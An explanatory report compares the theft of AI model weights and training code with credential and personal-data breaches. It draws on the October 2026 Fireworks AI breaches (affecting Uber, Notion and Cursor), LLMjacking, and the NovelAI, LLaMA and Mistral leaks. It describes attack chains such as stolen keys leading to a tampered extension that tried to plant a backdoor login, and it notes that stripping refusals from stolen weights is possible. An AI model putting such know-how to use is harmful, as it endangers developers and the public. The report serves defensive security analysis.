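# Theft of AI model weights and training code as a security harm distinct from credential and data breaches

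## Model weights, training code, credentials and personal data as things to steal

Theft of model weights is the unauthorised copying of the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a full copy and suitable hardware can run or alter the model without its developer's knowledge. Someone who steals training code takes the software, configurations and methods that a developer uses to train its models, and so gains the means to build a model rather than a finished one.

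Intruders at AI companies and their cloud providers also steal credentials and personal data. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to a system. Personal data is information about identifiable people, such as a name with a driving licence number. Data-breach laws and most companies' incident procedures developed around passwords and customer records. Whether weights and code need separate treatment depends on how much losing them differs from losing credentials or personal data.

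The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international panel of experts, reported no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. A Google threat report dated 8 September 2026 described spies and extortion gangs targeting proprietary models and AI research well outside the AI industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. SiliconANGLE reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, had worked several extortion cases in one quarter in which attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts. One group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless the company paid. That model was presumably far less capable than a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available, but criminals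 evidently now think such models are worth holding to ransom.

### What weights and training code are

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers, multiplies them through the grids layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Training software sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusting them slightly towards values that would have predicted the text better. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* describes the result as "a large file on a computer".

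Leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that spending. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting weights because they combine all the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model.

Training code is harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the broader term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern the training run itself, such as the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer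 further training. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its performance. The term includes knowledge in researchers' heads but excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

Such know-how can be a trick that fits in a few sentences or a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, and small insights can matter as much as big ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

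### Where they sit and who needs them

During training, the weights change constantly and sit on a few tightly managed clusters (large groups of specialised chips wired together). *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains how this changes when the model is served to customers. The developer loads identical finished copies onto many machines, often rented from outside clouds, and the copies stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. On rented machines, the developer controls its own software but not the building, the wiring or the other tenants.

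RAND counted five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access through an application programming interface (API, the channel through which customers' software sends requests), and installation on another organisation's premises. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said weights were also sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

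Many programs need access to the weights because a model uses them to produce every answer. Researchers also need access to test a model or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular purpose). But permission to use a model need not include permission to copy it. RAND observed that most uses do not require free read access to the whole file, so a developer can provide an interface that accepts a question and returns an answer without revealing the weights.

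No equivalent exists for training code. The people who improve it have to read and edit it, so it ends up on developers' drives and in shared documents and chat channels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be infeasible to isolate such material completely.

### Five points of comparison

| | Credential | Personal data | Model weights | Training code and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner cancel it? | Yes | No, but a warning helps | No | No |
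| Who suffers? | The account holder | The people described | The developer; possibly the public | The developer; possibly its country |
| What else does the thief need? | Very little | A fraud or a buyer | Chips and the architecture | Chips, data and engineers |
| How long is it valuable? | Until revocation | Often years | Months commercially; longer for misuse | Weeks to years |
| How does the loss show? | Bills, odd log-ins | Fraud, extortion, an investigation | Outbound traffic, or a copy in public | Often it does not |

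These assets differ most in whether they can be cancelled after a theft. After two breaches in October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, began revoking the compromised credentials, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Once revoked, a key is useless. Uber, the ride-hailing company, could not cancel the driver data that thieves reached through Fireworks, so it offered the affected drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). The thief still has the driver's licence number, but the driver can watch for fraud.

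When weights are stolen, there is nobody useful to warn, and the developer cannot disable the copy remotely. Police might seize it if they could find it. The stolen copy also lacks most of the model's safeguards, because the filters that screen requests and answers, and the monitors that lead to suspicious accounts being closed, are separate programs on the developer's servers. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but further training can remove it.

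The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and judges that theft could be worse. A developer planning an open release can remove dangerous material from the training data and test what happens when someone tampers with the model. A developer that expects to keep its weights private may have relied largely on safeguards that run on its servers, which don't protect a stolen copy.

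Who is likely to steal an asset depends on what else they need to use it. A stolen key to an AI service also gives the thief the use of the victim's hardware. Criminals have built a trade on this, called LLMjacking, in which they run language models at the victim's expense and often resell the access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the underground market. Greig reports the group's figures, which reach more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day and, at some organisations, $1 million before anyone cut off access.

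A thief needs chips to run stolen weights and must know the model's architecture, though RAND noted that the weights' structure may reveal it. Using a stolen training method takes much more: enough computing power for a training run, suitable data, and engineers who can carry out the run. A thief who lacks these can still sell the method to someone who has them.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have much commercial value. A thief selling access to a stolen model would have to compete on price with a developer that has far more chips. And if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a buyer can wait and get a similar model free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that gap at under a year, so a stolen model's commercial advantage probably fades quickly. Banerjee makes an exception for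 a model still used only internally, especially one that speeds up AI research, because nobody can download a substitute.

The argument is weaker for misuse. A model that can help with a dangerous task today will still be able to help in five years, even if newer models outperform it on benchmarks. That danger declines only as defences improve or the same help becomes available elsewhere.

A method can give its holder an advantage for weeks or for years, depending on how soon something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently. During that time, the holder can use it in one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a thief who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

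Stealing a model's weights overlaps a little with stealing its training code, because the weights reveal some of the techniques used to make the model, though it is unclear how much. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them.

The theft of a model harms its developer first. For many providers the trained model is the entire product, as Jain and colleagues point out, and a competitor with a copy can serve it at negligible extra cost. But an unusually large share of the possible damage falls on people with no connection to the company. A firm deciding what to spend on security has less reason to count their losses than its own.

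For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first for importance, and no company could carry out that strategy alone. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but those firms would not obviously profit from a government deterrence strategy.

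Theft of weights or code is also harder to notice than theft of credentials. LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models on a victim's account, shows up on the victim's bill, sometimes within hours. Copying weights or code leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Frontier weights take up terabytes, according to RAND in 2024, so defenders have some chance of spotting the transfer. They have no such chance with a training method that takes only a few lines of code, because an employee can memorize it and leave.

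The absence of confirmed weight thefts up to December 2025 is weak evidence that none took place. According to Fixed Intel's account of a Google study, the intruders in most of the cloud break-ins studied aimed to copy large volumes of data silently, without immediate extortion, and some groups with links to Iran and China kept their access for more than a year and a half. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

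Banerjee suggests that a developer could detect a stolen model published online by training the original to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on any suspicious model that appears. Researchers have yet to make such marks reliably survive modification of the model, and the developer cannot test a copy that the thief runs in private.

### Stolen credentials as the means, stolen weights as the result

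The theft of one of these four goods often leads to the theft of another. RAND lists the compromise of existing credentials among the main routes to model weights, because a system has trouble telling a thief with a valid key from the employee or program that normally uses it. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber's alerts never fired when an attacker used Fireworks' own valid credentials to read Uber's driver data.

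One key can also give an attacker access to others. David recounts that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had issued a key to Fireworks. That key gave access to stored records of coding sessions, which contained more credentials that the attacker then used.

Intruders can get an equally mixed set of assets from a single break-in. SecurityBrief reported that an AI media company in one of Mandiant's extortion cases lost source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets (the keys and tokens programs use). At Fireworks, intruders reached data that included a few customers' secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights, according to the Chinese-language account *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

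An incident that begins with stolen credentials can end with stolen model weights. If the company labels it only a credential breach, it may revoke the credentials, which is the standard response, and treat the matter as closed. Revoking them keeps the intruder from coming back, but the intruder still has any weights already copied.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Writers on AI security use "systemic risk" in three senses. In discussions of supply chains (the outside cloud platforms, software and services a product depends on), it means harm that spreads from one firm to others connected to it. In AI safety, it often means catastrophic harm to the public, for instance if someone used a stolen model without its safeguards to help make a biological weapon. In the EU's AI Act, it is a legal term tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

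A theft can fit one sense but not another. The Fireworks breaches exposed data belonging to several companies but, as far as anyone has found, did not endanger the public. The quiet theft of one frontier model might endanger the public without disrupting any other firm.

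## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and sells tools for training them further. By November 2026 it had more than 10,000 customers, including the workspace app Notion and the coding company Cursor, and investors had valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Intruders breached its systems twice in October, exposing credentials, personal data, datasets and some model weights. Several customers spent the following weeks working out what they had lost.

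### The two bulletins

On 6 October Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. According to 杨, it published its first bulletin on 9 October. The bulletin said the intruder had got into the settings of evaluation jobs, the tests customers run to see how well a model performs, in a limited number of accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens in those settings. David records that Fireworks said at the time it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, or to the requests and answers passing through its service.

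The second break-in began two weeks later, on 23 October, when attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder reached the machines through that provider and ran what Fireworks, in a statement that Greig quotes, called an "unauthorized workload", which could mean anything from running a language model to searching through files. Fireworks noticed the same day, and 杨 reports that it had seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal carried, that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

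On 9 November Fireworks published a second bulletin, after bringing in Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Fireworks now said that the early October intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". By this account, the intruder reached model weights in the first break-in, although Fireworks had earlier found no evidence of access to models in that incident.

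Fireworks' first statement, made three days after it found the intruder, may have been true, since a company still reading its logs can truthfully say it has no evidence of something it later finds. But a customer with a private model on the platform would reasonably have been reassured by it, and the public correction took a month. The delay probably did little further harm to the owners of the weights, because they could do little about a copied model anyway. It did more harm to anyone whose keys turned up only in the later findings, because those keys kept working until their owners were warned and could replace them.

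### What "incomplete" weights might be

The word "incomplete" is ambiguous. 杨, writing in Chinese, translates it as unfinished weights, which suggests a model saved partway through training. Such a model usually runs, though it performs worse than the finished version would, and someone with enough chips could continue training it. "Incomplete" could also mean that the intruder reached only some of a finished model's files. A model with missing layers is close to useless, because each layer uses the previous layer's output.

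The models were probably not very dangerous. Fireworks deals in open-weight models, so most of what its customers train there probably starts from a model anyone can download. In that case, a thief would gain only the customer's adjustments. Those may have cost the customer a lot of money and may reflect private data, but they are unlikely to give a thief abilities far beyond what is already free. This is an inference from what Fireworks sells, since neither Greig nor Claims Journal names a model or its owner.

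The published accounts also differ on whether the weights left Fireworks' systems. David writes only that the attacker reached them, while 杨 treats them as leaked. The difference hardly matters for a key, since anyone who can read a key can use it, but weights are much larger, and an intruder who can open the folder still has to transfer the files out.

The repairs 杨 lists were reasonably thorough. Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials in bulk, removed unneeded account permissions, isolated infected systems and restricted access to storage. It also moved some training jobs into a separate environment with extra protection and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading training datasets themselves. These measures protect future models, but they do not affect any copies of the incomplete weights or datasets that someone may have already made.

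The stolen secrets were easier to deal with because they could be cancelled, though not all by Fireworks. Other companies had issued many of the keys that customers stored on its platform, and only those companies could cancel them. The billing records included addresses, invoices and account balances, which nobody can take back either. They did not include card numbers, because Fireworks does not store them.

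Fireworks notified law enforcement and the customers it found to be affected. Those customers then had to decide whom to tell in turn.

### Uber's drivers

An intruder used Fireworks' credentials to access Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun containing it. At least one credential evidently still worked after the first repairs. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to use, as David explains, so the intruder did not need to break into Uber's own systems.

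Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October, and Uber immediately cut its data connections with Fireworks. By 13 October Uber had established that someone had used the credentials to access its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November.

*Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports from the Iowa filing that the intruder got images of driving licences along with licence numbers, names, postal addresses and dates of birth, and that the theft affected 149,346 people across the country, 2,999 of them in Iowa. Bureau of AI reported an early tally of only 7,870, based on three states' notices, and said Uber had found no misuse of the data so far.

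Uber could stop further access within hours of hearing about the breach, but it could not recall the licence images already taken. State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data leaks, so there is an exact public count of the affected drivers. For the weights, the only public description is "a limited set of accounts", which does not include the number of models, who owned them or what they could do.

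### Notion's chat transcripts

Fireworks did not tell Notion about the incident until 2 November. Notion then disconnected its systems and deleted all the data it had in Fireworks' system. The deletion came nine days after the second intrusion and almost four weeks after the first, so it protected only data that had not already been copied. On 6 November Fireworks added that intruders might have reached customer data, Greig reports.

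The exposed material included transcripts of people's conversations with Notion's AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the material came from fewer than 1% of workspaces and that Notion could not attribute most of the transcripts. Notion cannot warn the people it is unable to identify, though a thief may also struggle to connect an anonymous transcript to a person. The sensitivity of the transcripts is hard to judge in bulk because they can contain anything a user typed, from a shopping list to a draft contract.

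Fireworks emphasised that its main services keep no customer data by default and that it had no evidence of anyone seeing prompts or answers in its live traffic. Chat transcripts were still lost, most likely because of how Notion used the company. Besides running open-weight models for Notion's product, Fireworks sorted conversations into categories for Insights, a feature that showed Notion's customers how their staff were using AI. This work probably needed a stored batch of past conversations, and a promise not to keep live traffic does not cover files a customer hands over for processing. Notion has switched Insights off and no longer serves open-weight models through Fireworks.

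### From a storage key to a tampered extension

Cursor's losses went furthest from the original theft. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, sets out the sequence.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where it shared data for training models. An attacker obtained the key and copied records of coding sessions in which an AI agent had worked on users' software. The records were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their code out of training. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not alter anything, which in theory should have limited the damage to the copied records.

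But a few of the records contained credentials that Cursor's redaction had missed. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had such credentials exposed. The attacker used these credentials to get into several online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached some customer-support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, more credentials that users had sent to the support team, and some of Cursor's archived source code.

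The attacker used one of the stolen credentials to get into the cache from which Cursor served extensions, the add-on programs that developers install in their editor. On 29 October the attacker replaced copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with altered versions. Cursor served these for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. The attacker had not breached Anthropic, and the public registry from which Cursor takes its extensions never held the altered files.

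The altered extension tried to give the attacker a hidden way to log in to each developer's machine. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October, this step failed on most machines because the attacker's code had errors and needed administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. The extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker and left files that would remain after it was removed. If the code had worked, the attacker could have reached the software of up to 5,000 developers who may never have heard of Fireworks.

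Cursor's first notice had the same problem as Fireworks' first bulletin. It identified one altered version of the extension and said there was no evidence that others were affected. Two weeks later, the company listed two versions and said the incident had started at Fireworks.

Cursor could repair much of the damage. It took the extension down, rebuilt the marketplace and replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were exposed. It emailed administrators a list of the keys they needed to replace and asked the companies that had issued those keys to cancel them. Cursor last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

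The attacker still has the archived source code. The company says only that the archived repositories were not used in production and that it keeps the code it ships in a separate system, which the attacker never reached. This makes it unlikely that anyone tampered with the product, but leaves open whether any of the archived code was related to model training. The session records were also training data, and Cursor cannot get them back by changing a key.

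### One intruder or several

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, and all three incidents came after Fireworks found that its credentials had been misused. A single intrusion is an obvious guess, but David points out that no public source confirms it.

The dates link only Uber's loss to a particular break-in. Someone read Uber's data on 7 October, more than two weeks before the second break-in, through the cloud provider, so that loss must have come from the first. Cursor gives no date for the theft of its storage key, which could have happened in either. Notion's late warning would fit the second break-in, but investigators were still finding losses from the first in November.

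It is not certain that the same people were behind both breaches. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks linked the early October breach to a known criminal group but gave no information about who was responsible for the later one. The company's statement, quoted by Greig, calls the 24 October intruder "the unauthorized third party", which could imply an intruder already mentioned, but this is weak evidence that the two were the same. On 20 November, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) still relied on Cursor's account for the link between the stolen key and the extension. 杨 reports that Fireworks had not ruled out finding further damage.

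### LLMjacking and the weights

Fireworks described the group as LLMjackers, who resell stolen access to language models. The trade works because AI services bill the account owner for every request, no matter who sends it. A reseller sets up a gateway that accepts requests from paying customers and forwards them using stolen keys. The customers get cheap access to good models, and the reseller has almost no costs.

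Google's security teams have seen LLMjacking groups specialise, with some breaking in and then handing over to others who resell the access. Mandiant dealt with several cases in 2026 at banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Google contrasts LLMjacking with cryptojacking, in which intruders secretly mine cryptocurrency on a victim's machines. Cryptojacking uses up resources gradually, whereas an LLMjacker can run up a very large bill in an afternoon.

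Google puts the cost at over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Headlines such as *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) lead with the larger figure. That figure is the top of the range, and Mandiant's cases are probably worse than most, since a company with an unexpected $500 charge does not hire incident responders. At $100,000 a day, a bill takes ten days to reach $1 million, so someone watching the account can end even a bad case fairly quickly by cancelling the key.

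Fireworks was an attractive target for a group in this trade because thousands of companies had accounts there, and many had also stored keys to other services. It also had machines suited to running models, which may explain the unauthorised workload on 24 October, but Fireworks' statement does not describe the workload in enough detail to tell.

The group's business suggests that the intruders came across the weights rather than targeting them. A stolen key gives access to the victim's chips, while a thief with stolen weights has to find chips and then compete with free models. An unfinished variant of an open-weight model, tuned to one company's needs, would be a poor product for that market. The first things known to have been stolen were keys, and someone copying files in bulk from a customer's account could easily have picked up datasets and weights along with them.

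On balance the weights look like a by-product, but there are reasons for doubt. Other criminals that Mandiant encountered in 2026 had taken proprietary models to demand a ransom, so a gang that stumbles on a model may well see money in it. If one group breaks in and another profits, the first group also has somewhere to sell whatever it finds. The evidence for the resale motive comes from the early October break-in, and if somebody else was behind the second, their aims are unknown. Even if the weights were taken by accident, their owners have little reason for comfort, because the stolen copy is just as usable.

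Only credentials and data visibly spread from firm to firm in October. A key issued to Fireworks led, through other keys, to an altered extension that at most 5,000 developers received, and Fireworks' own credentials led to the licences of nearly 150,000 drivers. Nobody has reported any use of the weights. They may have been fragments of models with little value to anyone else. Somebody may also be running them privately, which might not be discovered in the ways the other losses were, through monitoring, a publicly visible malicious program and investigations of logins. The Fireworks breaches are good evidence that a supplier's stolen keys can hurt its customers' customers, but cases in which the weights became public are much more useful for judging what happens when a complete and valuable model gets out.

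## What happened after the NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral weights got out

At least three times between 2022 and 2024, complete sets of weights became public that their owners had meant to keep private or share only with selected people. Intruders took an image model from NovelAI, a small subscription service, in October 2022. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and an early model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, both apparently through people who had permission to use them. All three models are now obsolete, but enough time has passed to see what their owners could do about the copies and how other people used them.

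### The break-in at NovelAI

Anlatan's NovelAI started in 2021 as an AI story-writing tool. On 3 October 2022 it added a service that generated anime-style pictures from keywords, for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and released both the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Anyone could then download the files and make the same kind of pictures at home for free.

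Anlatan had made the model by further training the image model Stable Diffusion on a large collection of anime pictures. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights that August, so the thieves gained only the results of Anlatan's further training.

Anlatan responded with takedown notices. In one sent to the code-sharing site GitHub in late November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's page linked to the stolen files and included some of Anlatan's server software from a private repository. Anlatan also listed 23 copies of the page that other users had made. Earlier that month, the company had sent Google a notice about leaked checkpoint files (saved weights), according to a repost in the forum thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*.

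Such notices can get a page or a link removed, but not the files on people's own computers. They also depend on someone recognising the stolen model, which became harder once hobbyists began merging its weights with those of other models to make new ones. In the forum thread *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the stolen weights asked the maker of another model whether it contained them. The maker had not started from the NovelAI model but thought it might have come in through a merge, and could not remember which models had been merged. Anlatan had little chance of finding out whether a model contained its weights if the model's own maker didn't know.

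In August 2024, NovelAI itself published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use, but not commercial use. That model was presumably among the stolen files, since the theft came three days after the service opened. By the time of the release, NovelAI had newer models to sell, and the theft evidently did not put it out of business. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, its latest model is an original design that took 268,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips to train.

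### Leaks by people with permission

Meta announced LLaMA at the end of February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied for access. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that someone posted a link to the whole model on the anonymous forum 4chan about a week after Meta began taking requests. Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that the source was most likely someone with early access. Meta did not deny the leak when the news site Vice asked about it.

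The Mistral case is clearer because the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained it. Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that some people suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately. According to Dataconomy (2024), Mensch wrote on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, LLaMA's openly released successor, to start working with a few customers quickly.

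The leaked copy was quantised: Mistral had stored its numbers less precisely so that it would run on weaker machines. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model. A company might be able to use the watermark to identify the customer responsible for a leak, but it does not stop the copy from running. Mensch left a comment under the Hugging Face post suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not demand a takedown.

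Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old, Mistral gave away other models, and the company had made progress since. Meta was in a similar position, since it had already decided to share LLaMA with many outsiders and later released Llama 2 to the public. The leak was more serious for Anlatan, which lost exclusive control of a paid product days after launching it.

Whether weights are stolen or leaked matters mainly for prevention and legal action. Better defences against intruders would not have stopped the employee at Mistral's customer, who already had the file. Mistral could in principle have taken legal action against that customer for breaking an agreement, an option Anlatan did not have because it had no agreement with its intruders. Once the files were public, how they got out made no difference to anyone outside these companies.

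### What people did with the copies

The most detailed measurement of a leak's effects comes from China. Before October 2022, the country had no AI image service of its own, and government policy, language barriers and payment restrictions kept people from using foreign ones. Tutorials for the stolen NovelAI model then spread quickly on Chinese social media.

Zhang and colleagues used the NovelAI leak as a natural experiment. They collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a platform where customers hire artists, and compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the stolen model could produce, with wallpapers, which it did badly. If the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel, any gap that opened between them after the leak measures its effect. They reported that the average price of character drawings fell by 64%, while orders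 rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

Those three figures cannot all be right. Revenue is price multiplied by orders, so a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would leave revenue about a fifth lower. The error arose because Zhang and colleagues estimated the changes in logarithms and read them directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted correctly, their estimates show that price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76%.

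The general pattern is plausible, but the study compares only two markets, and other free anime models were spreading around the same time. Most of the growth came from cheap personal commissions. Artists who had joined before the leak still won 97% of completed orders, so newcomers with the software did not take over the market. The study did not measure how many subscriptions NovelAI lost. It probably lost few in China, where people could hardly subscribe.

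It is harder to tell what people built because of the LLaMA leak. Stanford researchers soon made Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, but Meta had already offered the model to academics. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, described it as ironic that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules.

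The Mistral model attracted attention for its results in early community tests, where it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had given away, and on one benchmark trailed only OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Within days someone had converted the compressed copy back to a full-size format, which could not restore the lost precision but made the model easier to train further. In some tests the leaked model also outperformed Mistral Medium, the company's stronger paid model, whose weights it kept private, so the leak may have cost Mistral some sales.

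### The harm on record

The best-documented harm from models like NovelAI's is fake sexual imagery of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how derivatives of the first Stable Diffusion models became effective at making it. Stability AI had released the original with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content, but anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off, and nobody could enforce the licence. The month after the release, a method appeared for teaching such a model a particular person's appearance from a few photographs.

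NovelAI's model belongs to this family, but Stability AI had released the underlying weights for free. The stolen version produced only anime characters, so it was poorly suited to faking photographs. It can account for at most a small part of the abuse.

Later evidence also points to openly released models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that makes fake nude images, found 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of which their publishers explicitly described as sexual. Many were small add-ons that adapt a larger model, and about two thirds of these add-ons were for SDXL or Flux, newer models whose developers had published the weights. The study found the harmful models hard to remove permanently and recommended that platforms focus on keeping them from being published.

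The record for LLaMA consists mostly of predictions. The Verge reported that the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". *Runaway LLaMA* accepted that the risk was real but argued that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done far more good than harm. Both views are hard to check because a phishing email does not show which model wrote it, and the owner of a leaked model never sees what people ask their private copies to do.

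### Whether anyone had stolen weights by December 2025

The NovelAI theft looks like a counterexample to the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no thefts of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Zhang and colleagues give the date hackers took the model, and Anlatan stated in a notice to GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that a user was distributing it without permission. The notice does not describe the break-in, but it seems too strict to require a full account from the victim before calling the theft confirmed, since few burglary victims publish one.

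Both accounts can be true if "model weight theft" means an outsider breaking in and taking the private weights of a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose AI, which it defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks, and NovelAI's model only generated images. LLaMA and the Mistral model could do many tasks, but as far as anyone has established, people with permitted access leaked them. The report's box on weight security mentions "theft or leakage", which suggests that the report does not count a leak as a theft.

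This definition is sensible for a report about the most capable systems, but it is narrow, and anyone who reads the sentence on its own will probably conclude that nobody had ever stolen a model's weights. Journalists had overlooked NovelAI before. In March 2023, five months after the NovelAI files appeared, Futurism repeated Vice's view that LLaMA was likely the first proprietary AI to get out before its owner officially released it.

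The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not attribute the lack of confirmed thefts to good security. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. According to the report, developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated, but securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence that governments hold about possible attackers.

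Two incidents in 2026 came close to a confirmed theft, so the December 2025 statement now describes the present less well. Google's incident responders described an extortion gang that stole a healthcare company's model, but the company is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check what the model was. Fireworks confirmed that an intruder had reached incomplete weights but has not publicly established that the intruder copied them. Neither incident is clearly a theft of a general-purpose frontier model.

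Other incidents are called "model theft" even though they don't involve weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract abilities from its model Claude. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers without access to its weights. The same entry reports that a packaging error, rather than an intruder, made public 500,000 lines of source code for Anthropic's product Claude Code.

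### How far the old cases apply to a frontier model

These cases are good evidence that an owner cannot recall published weights. Copies of Anlatan's model stayed in circulation after the company sent takedown notices, as did copies of Mistral's model, which Mistral hardly tried to remove. This is true however capable the model is, because any model's files can be copied in the same way. Takedowns still have some value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from the big hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual users, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

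The small amount of documented harm from these leaks is much weaker evidence about the harm that leaking a current frontier model could cause. Meta meant LLaMA to compete with GPT-3, a model from 2020. By 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several developers released new models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A model too weak to give that help could not cause this kind of harm, however many people downloaded it.

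The older models also had close substitutes. People without the NovelAI files could adapt Stable Diffusion, and those without the leaked Mistral model could download Mixtral or Llama 2, so the leaks added fairly little to what people could already do. A stolen frontier model would give its holder abilities that no downloadable model yet has.

These three leaks are also a poor guide to how often weights are stolen secretly and what happens afterward, because all three models reached the public through someone who chose to post them. A spy agency would more likely keep its copy to itself. Chinese artists and university researchers would then gain nothing from the theft, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice any harm.

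The three leaks offer even less evidence about stolen training code. Only NovelAI is reported to have lost any, and it lost the finished model at the same time, which was all that most people needed to make pictures. NovelAI has since published the part of its training code that groups pictures by shape, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Any advantage competitors gained from the rest of the code cannot be separated from the effect of the model being freely available.

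## The Google trade secrets case and the theft of training code

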